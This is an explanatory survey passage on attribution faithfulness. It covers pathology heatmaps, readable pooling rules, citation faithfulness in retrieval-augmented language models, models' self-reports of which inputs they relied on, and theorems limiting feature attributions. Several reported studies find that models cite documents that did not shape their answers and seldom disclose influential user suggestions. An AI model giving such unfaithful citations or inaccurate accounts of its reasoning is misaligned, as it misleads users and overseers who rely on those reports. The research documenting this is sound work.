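Hense and colleagues tested heatmaps on four pathology datasets by deleting patches in order of importance and averaging the model's score for its original prediction as the slide emptied. If the heatmap is faithful, the score drops early and the average is low. These are the averages for TransMIL, an aggregator in which patches also exchange information before pooling:

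| Order of deletion | Tumour detection | Lung cancer subtype | HPV infection | TP53 mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Attention | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Single | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The "Single" method runs the model on one patch alone and uses the output as that patch's score. LRP did best on all four tasks, and it also did best with simple attention pooling.

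One slide shows why evidence against a prediction matters. The model wrongly classified a head and neck tumour as free of human papillomavirus (HPV). The LRP heatmap showed evidence for infection at the tumour's edge and stronger evidence against it inside the tumour. At the edge, a pathologist found the dense immune cells that often accompany HPV. The attention heatmap could not separate the two kinds of evidence. The Single method gave every patch a score between 0.95 and 0.97, even though the model's score for the whole slide was close to 0.

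Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2026, covering all 60 combinations of ten datasets, two networks for extracting patch features and three kinds of aggregator. They deleted each slide's patches in steps of 1%, from most to least important and then in reverse, and scored each heatmap by the area between the two resulting curves. They then ranked six methods and a random ordering on each slide.

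Single had the best mean rank, 1.8 out of 7, followed by LRP at 2.1 and Integrated Gradients at 2.8. Attention and two simpler gradient methods had mean ranks between 4.4 and 5.9, and in several settings attention did little better than random. Attention was more competitive in classification, especially tumour detection, where the assumption that a few malignant patches decide the answer is roughly true.

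The result for Single counts particularly against using attention weights as explanations. In simple attention pooling, a patch on its own always has a weight of one, so Single's scores don't depend on the attention weights. Yet Single was the most faithful method for those models. LRP was better only for TransMIL.

Integrated Gradients did no better than random on three of the four tasks in the 2024 table but came third overall in the 2026 study, which trained new models on different patch features and scored the deletions in both directions. A ranking of methods may therefore not hold for another model, and Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues recommend comparing several methods for each application.

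Their test handles redundancy better than leave-one-out, because patches that look alike tend to get similar scores, so the test removes them together. But it checks only the ranking of the patches, not whether the size of each score is right. A heatmap also doesn't show how the model combines regions. In *Symb-xMIL*, Luo, Hense and colleagues (2026) instead propose measuring how closely a model follows readable decision rules.

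Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also trained models to predict the total activity of a gene in a region of breast tissue, then compared the heatmaps with measurements of that activity at each spot, which the models had never seen. For one gene, Single, LRP and Integrated Gradients mostly had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measurements on three of four slides. Attention did worse for both genes tested. With four patients, this is only a demonstration. It also tests whether the model and the explanation together match the tissue, not whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

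Their analysis of HPV predictions revealed a possible shortcut. In one group of infected slides, the patches with the highest LRP scores contained many immune cells outside the tumour, and every slide in the group came from the tonsil. The model may have learned to recognise the tonsil, where many HPV-related tumours occur, instead of the infection. Testing it on uninfected tonsil tumours could help settle this, which the heatmap alone can't do.

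Doctors disagree about whether they need such explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 37 experts that treated accuracy and performance on new data as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability as only recommended.

### Pooling rules with readable contributions

Developers can also choose a pooling rule whose contributions need no estimation. Ordinary attention pooling averages the patches and then classifies the average. Javed, Juyal and colleagues, in *Additive MIL*, reverse the order, so that the model scores each weighted patch separately and adds up the scores:

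$$\text{ordinary: } g\Big(\sum_k a_kh_k\Big),\qquad \text{additive: } \sum_k g(a_kh_k).$$

Each term in the additive version is one patch's exact contribution to the output, for or against each diagnosis. But if the weights sum to one, removing a patch raises the weights of the others, so its contribution is not the same as the effect of removing it.

Bergner and colleagues avoid this in EMIL, their model for finding tooth decay in X-rays. EMIL gives each patch a probability of decay $\tilde y_k$ and a weight $w_k$ between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the other patches' weights. The output is

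$$\hat y=\frac{\sum_k w_k\tilde y_k}{\max\big(\sum_k w_k,\;K_{\min}\big)},$$

with $K_{\min}=1$ for tooth decay. All the weights can be close to zero in a healthy mouth. While they total no more than 1, removing patch $i$ lowers the output by exactly $w_i\tilde y_i$.

Bergner and colleagues also state that removing a patch has no effect if the remaining weights total at least 1. That holds when the patches agree, but not in general. For example, two patches with full weight and probabilities of 1 and 0.2 give an output of 0.6, and removing the first lowers it to 0.2. The correct effect is still easy to calculate from the formula, but it is the effect of removing features that the network has already computed from overlapping areas of the image. Blanking out the same spot on the X-ray could therefore have a different effect.

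EMIL's readable rule did not reduce its accuracy. Bergner and colleagues trained EMIL on about 38,000 X-rays and tested it on 355 that dentists had annotated. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on images with and without decay, was 73.6%, compared with 73.3% for the ordinary network it was built on. Tooth decay suits this design because a single damaged spot is enough for a positive diagnosis.

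*Additive MIL* likewise claims performance similar to ordinary models, but adding up separate scores works less well when patches matter in combination. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) tested this on sets of handwritten digits, where it was known which digits counted as evidence. In one task, the model had to detect whether a set contained two consecutive digits between 0 and 4. In the other, it had to report whether a set contained an 8, a 9, both or neither. The explanation scores below measure how well each method identified the digits that supported or contradicted the answer. All figures are out of 100.

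| Model | Consecutive digits: prediction | Consecutive digits: explanation | 8 and 9: prediction | 8 and 9: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 85.7 | 61.5 | 99.1 | 53.1 |
| Additive MIL | 81.0 | 67.6 | 97.0 | 76.8 |
| TransMIL | 94.6 | 61.7 | 99.5 | 51.9 |
| CAR-MIL | 94.1 | 84.6 | 99.6 | 89.7 |

Additive MIL made the worst predictions on both tasks, and Hense and colleagues found the same on all three of their digit tasks. Its explanations were better than raw attention but far from perfect, because an exact account of a model's output also reproduces the model's mistakes. Attention did reasonably well when it only had to find supporting digits, scoring 86.8 on the second task. Its low scores come largely from the fact that it cannot identify contrary evidence.

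CAR-MIL, Chraki and colleagues' own method, adds a second set of attention weights during training. The second set must stay close to the first but lead to a different answer, so it points to evidence against the prediction. CAR-MIL avoids the loss of accuracy on these tasks, but it can't explain an already trained model.

In *ReaMIL*, Jung, Choi and Kim (2026) train a model to decide from a small set of patches. On lung cancer slides of about 6,000 patches, an average of 8 patches was enough for 90% confidence in the correct subtype, with no loss of accuracy. Training also penalises the model if the remaining patches support the correct answer, and without the selected patches its probability for that answer was almost zero. Jung and colleagues interpret this as showing that the rest of the slide is uninformative, but with only two subtypes, a probability near zero for one means near certainty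 about the other. A pathologist shown the rest of the tumour would be unlikely to reach the opposite diagnosis, so the selected patches may explain the model's decision faithfully even though it treats the rest of the slide strangely.

*CHARTER* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines a further problem, which arises when patches are selected in two stages. A filter first reduces the slide to 1,024 candidate patches, and a second step keeps 32. Researchers can then compare the prediction from the 32 patches with the prediction from either the whole slide or the candidates. In the main experiment, which drew the 32 at random to isolate the effect of the filter, the choice between these two reference predictions changed which of two filters looked better in 4 of 15 comparisons. For one genetic mutation, applying one of the filters, before the second step, changed the model's probabilities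 by an average of 16 to 23 percentage points, depending on the aggregator. A small set of patches can therefore reproduce the prediction from the candidates without reproducing the whole-slide diagnosis the doctor received.

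## Citations and a model's own account of the inputs it used

Most chatbot users see citations, which link a sentence to one of the documents the model received, but never see attribution scores. Some also ask the model what it based its answer on. Both the citations and the model's own account can mislead, because a document can support a statement without having affected it.

### Support and cause

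*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. It is *faithful* if, in addition, the model received the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Suppose a model answers that Germany's capital is Berlin and cites a document that says so. If the model answered from what it had learned in training and then attached a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, though the reader sees the same text as if the model had taken the answer from the document.

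Wallat and colleagues call the second pattern *post-rationalisation*. It can also produce incorrect citations, for example when the model cites a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin".

*Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (Albarede, Moreno and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that write citations along with the answer, systems that search for supporting documents afterwards, and methods that derive citations from quantities inside the model. Citations found by a later search can be faithful only by luck, because the search has no information about how the model reached its answer. Citations written along with the answer might be faithful, and most of the experiments concern these.

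A correct citation is enough for a reader who only wants evidence for a claim. But faithfulness matters to a supervisor who learns that a cited document is biased and needs to know whether the answer depended on it.

### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained to answer with citations, on real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the model again. The phrase alone is not evidence, so a model that cites the altered passage is probably matching words.

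Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the passage came from an unrelated search, 57% when it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The paper's headline claim that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful uses the highest of these rates. That rate measures how often the model cited a passage containing a planted phrase, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

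Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added control runs without the planted words. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

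Citations moved in this way for 14.0% of statements on the same search questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The controls mattered most for passages that the answer already cited elsewhere. The model cited 79% to 90% of these after planting, but it cited all of them without planting, because the researchers had selected only passages it already cited. When they counted only citations attached to the planted statement, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

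The test doesn't quite support Khan and Bhuyan's conclusion that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia questions. The citation of the cartoon is clearly bad, but the model may have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article both times, in which case the original citation was faithful. They also mention a more charitable reading of the second citation, which is that a model told to answer only from the passages could be following instructions when it cites the words once they are in the passage.

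They ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from this model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on one dataset. The rewards did not depend on whether a citation pointed to the passage the model had used.

To find the cause, Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal activity from one run into the other. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal state at the answer was not among the strongest influences. Citing may therefore run partly in parallel with answering, which would explain why four words can change a citation without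 changing the answer.

### Changing a fact in every passage

To find out where an answer came from, a tester has to change what the passages say. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, do this in three steps:

1. Ask a question with five retrieved passages, and find a number, often a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
2. Replace it with a false number everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
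3. Ask again and see which number comes back.

If the model gives the false number, its answer came from the passages, and if it gives the original, the answer came from its memory. The researchers discard cases where neither number appears. When they changed the year of the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967, which is wrong but faithful to the passages. When they changed the founding of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866, the same model still answered 1037 and cited two of the edited passages.

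The table shows the share of answers that came from memory. The main experiment shifted dates by 18 to 40 years, and two models were also tested with smaller and larger shifts.

| Model | Moved 2–5 years | Moved 18–40 years | Moved 120–200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | – | 1.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 6.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | – | 8.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% | 8.2% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.5% | 13.3% | 17.6% |
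| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 15.7% | – |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, but Llama-3.1-8B did so more often than a Qwen model almost twice its size. The dependence on distance makes it less clear what the test measures, since rejecting a date 150 years off may simply be good judgement. Abbas and colleagues accept that "resistance to contradicting evidence" describes the quantity better than "provenance" does, and they think the smallest change comes closest to measuring where answers come from.

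In about a quarter of the 14-billion-parameter model's cases, the answer gave both the false value from the edited passage and the true one, with a note that the source looked wrong. The researchers count these answers as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise that model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

The labels have other weaknesses. An early version of the test left passage titles unedited, so a model could read the year from the heading "2016 Summer Olympics" and appear to be using memory. Fixing this, and dropping cases where the question contained the number, cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Three annotators later judged 120 answers from the 14-billion-parameter model, and their majority view matched the automatic label for 83% of them. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the annotators attributed the answer to memory when it had been labelled as coming from the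 passages. The test also covers only answers that contain a suitable number, and in 19% to 24% of cases the model gave neither number.

A more basic limit is that changing only one of two matching inputs makes them conflict. Usually the passages and the memory agree, and the test can't show which one the model used in those cases, so the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be higher or lower than the test's 8%.

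### Can a checker spot answers from memory?

A citation doesn't show whether a model answered from the passages or from memory. The four largest models included citations in 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as in their answers from the passages.

The standard automatic check uses an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether a passage supports a statement. Abbas and colleagues measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the passages. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the entailment check averaged 0.51 over the six models. Three other entailment models did little better.

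They explain this as a structural problem, in which a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check. This explanation is convincing for ordinary use, but it doesn't account for their result, because they checked the answers against the edited passages, where the remembered number no longer appeared. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the number in none of the 35 answers from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited answers from the passages. A plain text search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The result apparently reflects a weakness in the entailment models, which failed to detect the changed number. In ordinary use, a text search would fail too, because the unedited passages still contain the number.

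They also compared ten methods on the same answers, mostly in their own reimplementations. These fall into four groups:

| What the methods measure | Number of methods | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's probabilities at the disputed number | 2 | 0.79 |
| The same change, averaged over the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67–0.70 |
| The effect of removing passages or keeping only some, including leave-one-out | 4 | 0.59–0.67 |
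| Whether the passages support the answer, or which source the model prefers | 2 | 0.46–0.51 |

ContextCite, the surrogate method, scored 0.51 in a separate run on Qwen2.5-7B. None of these methods was built to identify memory, so a low score here is not evidence that they fail at the task they were designed for.

Even the best methods mostly detect whether the model could have answered from memory, rather than whether it did. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages in 220 cases, yet it followed the edited passages in 191 of them. When the test was restricted to those 220 cases, the AUROC of the best signal fell from 0.78 to 0.65. At most 45% of the answers such a detector flagged as coming from memory really did. These figures assume that the detector is given the number in dispute, and it did noticeably worse without that information.

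### An input that no list includes

The model's memory behaves like a fourth, unlisted assessor, D, whom a tester can't remove. Suppose the rule is the maximum and D also gives the candidate an 8. The output is then 8 even if a tester removes A, B and C together. Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both give the three listed assessors zero, although A's 8 would have been enough without D. Those zeros correctly describe the effect of removing the scores, but a reader could easily conclude that the scores were irrelevant.

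*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested attribution methods on models that had memorised new material. The researchers trained three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They gave each test question six passages, three from that collection and three from texts left out of the training. They kept only questions that the retrained model answered correctly without passages and the original model did not. They then tested whether four attribution methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, could distinguish the two kinds of passage. The methods' AUROC was about 0.5, and the best method labelled 52% of passages correctly.

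These labels record which collection a passage came from, not whether the model used its memory of that passage. A model may have failed to learn a training passage, or may have learned the facts in a withheld one from earlier training, so even an ideal method might score well below perfect. Still, the result agrees with the ContextCite result in Abbas and colleagues, who used a very different design. The attribution methods also ranked the passages differently before and after the extra training. Agreement between the two rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, on a scale that gives most weight to the top places and where 1 means identical rankings.

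Researchers can estimate how much a model relies on its own knowledge on average, but the average gives little information about any single answer. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) treats the model's knowledge as one source alongside a user's claim and a document. Telling Qwen3-8B to answer only from its own knowledge raised its relative reliance on that knowledge from 45.6% to 60.0%, so the other two sources still had a large share.

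### Asking the model what it relied on

A model can at least mention its memory when asked what it used. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models questions that included an answer suggested by the user, and told them to end with a line stating what they had relied on. To check these reports, the researchers asked each question four more times without the suggestion. If a model had given the suggested answer at first but gave it at most once in the four repeats, they counted the suggestion as influential. If it gave that answer again in at least three repeats, they counted the suggestion as having no influence.

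Nine of the models disclosed only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini disclosed 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds of suggestion, ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. Random guessing would score 0.50.

Training made models' accounts of the inputs they used much more accurate. Zhou and colleagues trained four smaller open models on the models' own responses, correcting only the final line to match the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When they instead trained a model to state the influence in its reasoning, the reasoning reached 0.74, but the final answer that users read stayed at 0.50.

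Under their leave-one-out criterion, the correct report could be that the model relied on neither of two documents that made the same claim.

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model produces a report of which input it used. Four open models answered simple questions with a one-sentence document, then stated whether the answer came from the document or their own knowledge. Between the answer and the report, the researchers edited the model's cache, its stored record of the text it has already processed. Replacing the cached document never changed the report, but replacing the cached question and answer with those from a run with a different kind of document always did. The report therefore depends on traces left while the model was answering, which makes it better than a guess made afterwards from the visible text.

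However, the traces may record only that a matching document was available. When the document stated that Paris is the capital of France, the models reported relying on it, which counts as the expected report in the experiment. This is a false attribution by Zhou and colleagues' standard, since the models would have answered "Paris" without the document. Grading such a self-report requires first deciding what "relied on" means.

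Models' reports of how they weigh different considerations are also partly accurate. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices that followed particular weights, and the weights it then reported correlated at 0.54 with the ones it used. The untrained model's guesses correlated at 0.10, so the trained model was not just guessing what a sensible chooser would do. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compared the attribute that models named as decisive with the one inferred from their choices. The two matched in 57% of decisions about drugs, 70% about policy and 56% about software.

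### What would the missing picture change?

Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, put similar questions to ten models that take both text and images. Each item had two inputs, such as a film's plot summary and its poster. The model received one of them, gave an answer, predicted the answer it would give with both, and indicated whether the one input was sufficient. The researchers then supplied both inputs and compared the results. They tested each model on four tasks, with each of the two inputs missing in turn, for a total of 80 settings.

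| Task | Median predicted change | Median actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres, from plot summary and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
| Whether a function is even or odd, from a formula and a graph | 0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network, from text and a diagram | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions, from two sets of camera views | 1.8% | 28.7% |

Answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 settings. In the other two, no answers changed at all.

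Part of this gap comes from how the question is asked. A poster could shift the answer to any of dozens of genre combinations, so the current answer may be the best single guess even when it will probably change. The prompt also included a remark that repeating the current answer was normal. Removing that remark for two models raised their median predicted change on films from 10.3% to 32.0%, which is still far too low. Asking for a self-report can alter an answer, but the gap remained when the researchers used the same prompt on both sides.

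The question about sufficiency is fairer, because a model can say it needs more information without guessing what the new answer would be. On films, the models flagged a need for more information in a median of only 13.9% of the cases where the answer then changed. When they did, the answer changed 77.6% of the time, hardly more than the 70.1% for all films, so the flags carried little information. The models did much better on the driving questions, where they flagged 58.6% of the changes and the answer nearly always changed after a flag.

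The researchers also gave the models both inputs and asked what answer each input would have supported alone. On films, the models reported that neither input was enough in 14% of cases, but the actual figure was 38%. On the driving questions, human annotators had marked which camera views contained the evidence. When an account singled out one set of views, it matched the marked set 97% of the time if it came from the models' own reports, and 87% of the time if it was based on which set reproduced the answer. The models' reports seem to match where the evidence is, which a human reader would find plausible, more closely than what the answers depended on.

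Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that any test based only on a model's outputs measures *self-consistency*, or whether its explanation is consistent with its other outputs, and not whether the explanation matches the computation. Javadov and colleagues accept this and claim only to test behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) defend the behavioural standard in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, which is also how researchers judge surrogate models.

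The objection is right that a report can pass such a test by fitting every output and still be wrong about the computation, as with the two programs that take the panel's maximum from different assessors. But if a model reports that the poster would change nothing and its answer then changes, the report has failed the test, because it was wrong about the model's behaviour, whatever computation produced the answer. Javadov and colleagues mostly found failures, so the objection only slightly weakens their conclusion.

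This objection applies more strongly to the improved reports in Zhou and colleagues, whose models may have learned to predict their own answers without any access to what caused them. A supervisor could accept that if the predictions stayed accurate on new kinds of input. But the improvement carried over only partly to kinds of information absent from the training, and models trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of other sources.

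## What attributions provably cannot tell, and how hard they are to compute

Some limits on attributions hold no matter how much computing power is available. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a family of methods including the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing at what the model would do if an input were slightly different, even though people often use them to answer that question. Other proofs show that explaining a vote among several models can take an infeasible amount of computing power.

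### Two panels with the same attribution

Assessors A, B and C again give 8, 8 and 2, and the reference value is 5. The first panel takes the ordinary mean. The second panel's designers distrust very high scores from A, so they adjust A's score $s$ before taking the mean. A score from 5 to 7 counts as $2s-5$, and a score above 7 counts as $16-s$.

| A's score | Output of the first panel | A's score after adjustment | Output of the second panel |
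|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 5.67 | 9 | 6.33 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 9 | 6.33 | 7 | 5.67 |

Both panels give the candidate a 6. The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients also assign 1 to A, 1 to B and −1 to C in both panels. Yet if A had given a 9, the first panel's output would have risen and the second's would have fallen. A supervisor who reads A's +1 as "a higher score from A would have helped" is therefore wrong about the second panel.

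The attribution depends only on how a panel treats A's actual score and the reference value. The two panels agree on how to treat an 8 and a 5, but differ on the scores between them and above 8.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen whenever four premises hold:

1. *Completeness*. This is the Shapley value's efficiency axiom under another name: the attributions add up to the change in output from the reference values.
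2. *Linearity*. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. This is why B and C don't affect A's +1.
3. *A moderately rich class of models*. The supervisor can't rule out models that behave in either of the suspected ways near the actual input and follow a simple bent line elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this. The reference value must also lie outside the range in question, as 5 lies outside the range from 7 to 9.
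4. *A hypothesis test*. The supervisor wants to decide between two behaviours near the actual input, such as rising and falling, and sees only the attribution.

The test's specificity is its chance of answering "rising" when the output rises, and its sensitivity is its chance of answering "falling" when the output falls. Both figures are for the model on which the test does worst. The theorem is

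$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

The proof constructs a pair of models like the two panels, one rising near the actual input and the other falling. Completeness and linearity tie the attribution to the outputs at the actual value and the reference value, so changing each model's shape away from the actual input can make the two attributions equal. The test then receives the same attribution for both models and must answer "falling" with the same probability, say 70%. It is right 70% of the time about the falling model and 30% of the time about the rising one, which is no better than tossing a weighted coin and ignoring the attribution.

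The reverse also happens. A third panel could treat A's scores of 7 and above the same way the first does, but count a 5 from A as a 2. A's attribution would then be 2 instead of 1, although the two panels respond identically to any small change in A's 8.

The theorem covers inputs that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same proof to work for inputs with more than a few possible values. A document has only two, since it is either in the prompt or absent. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out using attributions to predict the effect of removing a document, although the earlier example of the maximum and the median shows that removal can have different effects even when Shapley values are equal. The theorem does apply when a supervisor asks what would have happened if assessor A had been one point less generous.

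One of their motivating examples, from cancer trials, is less clear-cut for this reason. Researchers had read Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this example if a trial can only apply a criterion or drop it. The researchers' reading is still unsafe, because the effects of a criterion that helps in some combinations and hurts in others can average out to zero.

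### Do real models behave this badly?

Because a worst case might never occur in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues also studied a very simple family of models, the curves $ax^n-x$ with a randomly drawn $a$. For a suitable choice of reference data, the sign of any complete and linear attribution at $x=1$ disagrees with the direction of the curve there at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved individual features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the model's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The image result is weaker evidence about aggregators because each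 feature was a single pixel, a far smaller unit than a document or a score.

The theorem doesn't apply to gradients because they aren't complete. A's gradient is +1/3 in the first panel and −1/3 in the second, so it distinguishes the two, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients always succeed for small enough changes. However, the gradient in the second panel doesn't show that the output would also fall if A's score dropped from 8 to 5.

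### Asking the model directly

The simplest way to tell the panels apart is to change A's score to 9 and run them again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated runs like this can reach any desired reliability. Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether changing an input by up to $\delta$ can move the output by $\varepsilon$. The supervisor tries $n$ random values in that range and reports an influence if any of them moves the output by more than $\varepsilon$. This test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

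$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n,$$

where $L$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With $L=1$, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten features at once, the number of runs rises to roughly 20,000, because it grows exponentially with the number of features.

The supervisor also has to know $L$, but knowing it doesn't make the attributions sufficient, because the impossibility proof also holds for models with a bounded rate of change. In both panels, the output changes by at most two thirds of a point for each point of A's score, and a supervisor who knew this still couldn't tell the panels apart using the attribution.

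### Why ensembles are hard to explain

Direct runs also become impractical when a question covers every combination of many inputs. Bassan and colleagues studied five questions about ensembles, which decide by a vote or weighted vote among smaller models. They asked how computing time grows with the size of the problem. "Fast" in the table means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.

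| Question about one output | One decision tree | Many trees | One linear model | Many linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these inputs guarantee the output, whatever the others are? | Fast | coNP-complete | Fast | coNP-complete |
| How few inputs need to change to alter the output? | Fast | NP-complete | Fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | Fast | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |
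| For what share of the other inputs' values does the output stay the same? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| What are the Shapley values? | Fast | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The other labels name classes of hard problems. No fast method exists for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They believe that $\Sigma_2^P$-complete problems are harder and that the counting problems labelled #P are harder still. The first and third questions are stricter than the sufficiency test described earlier, because the output must stay the same for every possible value of the other inputs, not just for one reference value.

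Two linear models are enough to make the first two questions hard. Suppose a yes on each of four inputs adds 3, 5, 8 and 13 points respectively. One model votes yes if the total is at least 19, the other votes yes if it is at most 19, and the ensemble outputs yes only if both do. Each model is easy to analyse alone, since adding up all the points gives the highest possible total. But the ensemble can output yes only if some of the numbers add up to exactly 19, and none do, so it always outputs no. Deciding whether any numbers on a list add up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, though it becomes easy when the numbers are small. Bassan and colleagues start their proof from this problem. For the smallest guaranteeing set, they need five linear models to reach the full difficulty shown in the table.

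A few decision trees are much easier. A tree sorts every case into one of its end points, or leaves, and all cases in a leaf get the same vote. With $k$ trees of $m$ leaves each, there are at most $m^k$ combinations of leaves to check. Three trees with 100 leaves each have up to a million combinations, which a computer can check, but 100 such trees have up to $10^{200}$. Finding the smallest guaranteeing set is hard even for one tree, but finding one from which no input can be dropped is feasible for a few trees. Bassan and colleagues advise developers who care about explanations to prefer a few deep trees to many shallow ones. Making each member tiny doesn't help if there are many, because the difficulty comes from the vote.

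These results are about explaining an ensemble by the features its members receive. The problem is easier for a supervisor who treats the members' votes as the inputs, because a weighted vote is a single linear model. The first three questions can then be answered quickly. Shapley values remain hard to compute in general, but they are fast if the weights are small whole numbers. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that when each input has only a few possible values, Shapley values are fast to compute for a sum of separate functions, but #P-complete once a cutoff turns the sum into a decision. Explaining a panel's average can therefore be much easier than explaining its decision to accept or reject.

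### What hardness means for estimates

A hardness proof shows that no method is fast on every case, assuming the standard conjectures about these complexity classes. Many cases are manageable, such as a prompt with ten documents, and general-purpose solvers can handle some large tree ensembles. Developers can also use fast exact methods for particular kinds of model, or statistical estimates. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) cites many examples of both.

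Shapley values are averages, so random sampling estimates them well. If the output is a probability, a standard sampling bound shows that about 3,000 random orderings of the inputs are enough to estimate one input's value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, regardless of how many inputs there are.

Sampling is much less useful for guarantees. With 40 yes-or-no inputs, there are about a trillion combinations, and just one of them might change the output. A supervisor who tries a million at random will almost certainly miss it, so finding no change doesn't establish that the output can't change. A more precise estimate doesn't help with the impossibility theorem either, since the two panels have identical attributions even when computed exactly.

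### Knowing what kind of rule it is

The theorem's third premise is the easiest to challenge, because a supervisor may know a good deal about the aggregator. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some model behaviour on other cases that the output alone does not rule out. Whether an explanation is informative depends on which models the reader considered possible beforehand.

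If a supervisor knows that the panel takes a weighted average, they can work out A's weight from its attribution of +1. A's score is 3 points above the reference value, so its weight must be 1/3, and a 9 from A would raise the output by a third of a point. If the supervisor knows only that a higher score never lowers the output, they can tell the direction of A's effect without the attribution.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees with a known maximum depth. A very deep tree can give each case in almost any finite set of other cases its own tiny leaf, so it can produce any outputs there without changing the SHAP values of the case being explained. A tree of depth 6 can't do this because it has at most 64 leaves. Gradients likewise are informative only if there is a limit on how fast they can change. Where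 one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is too.

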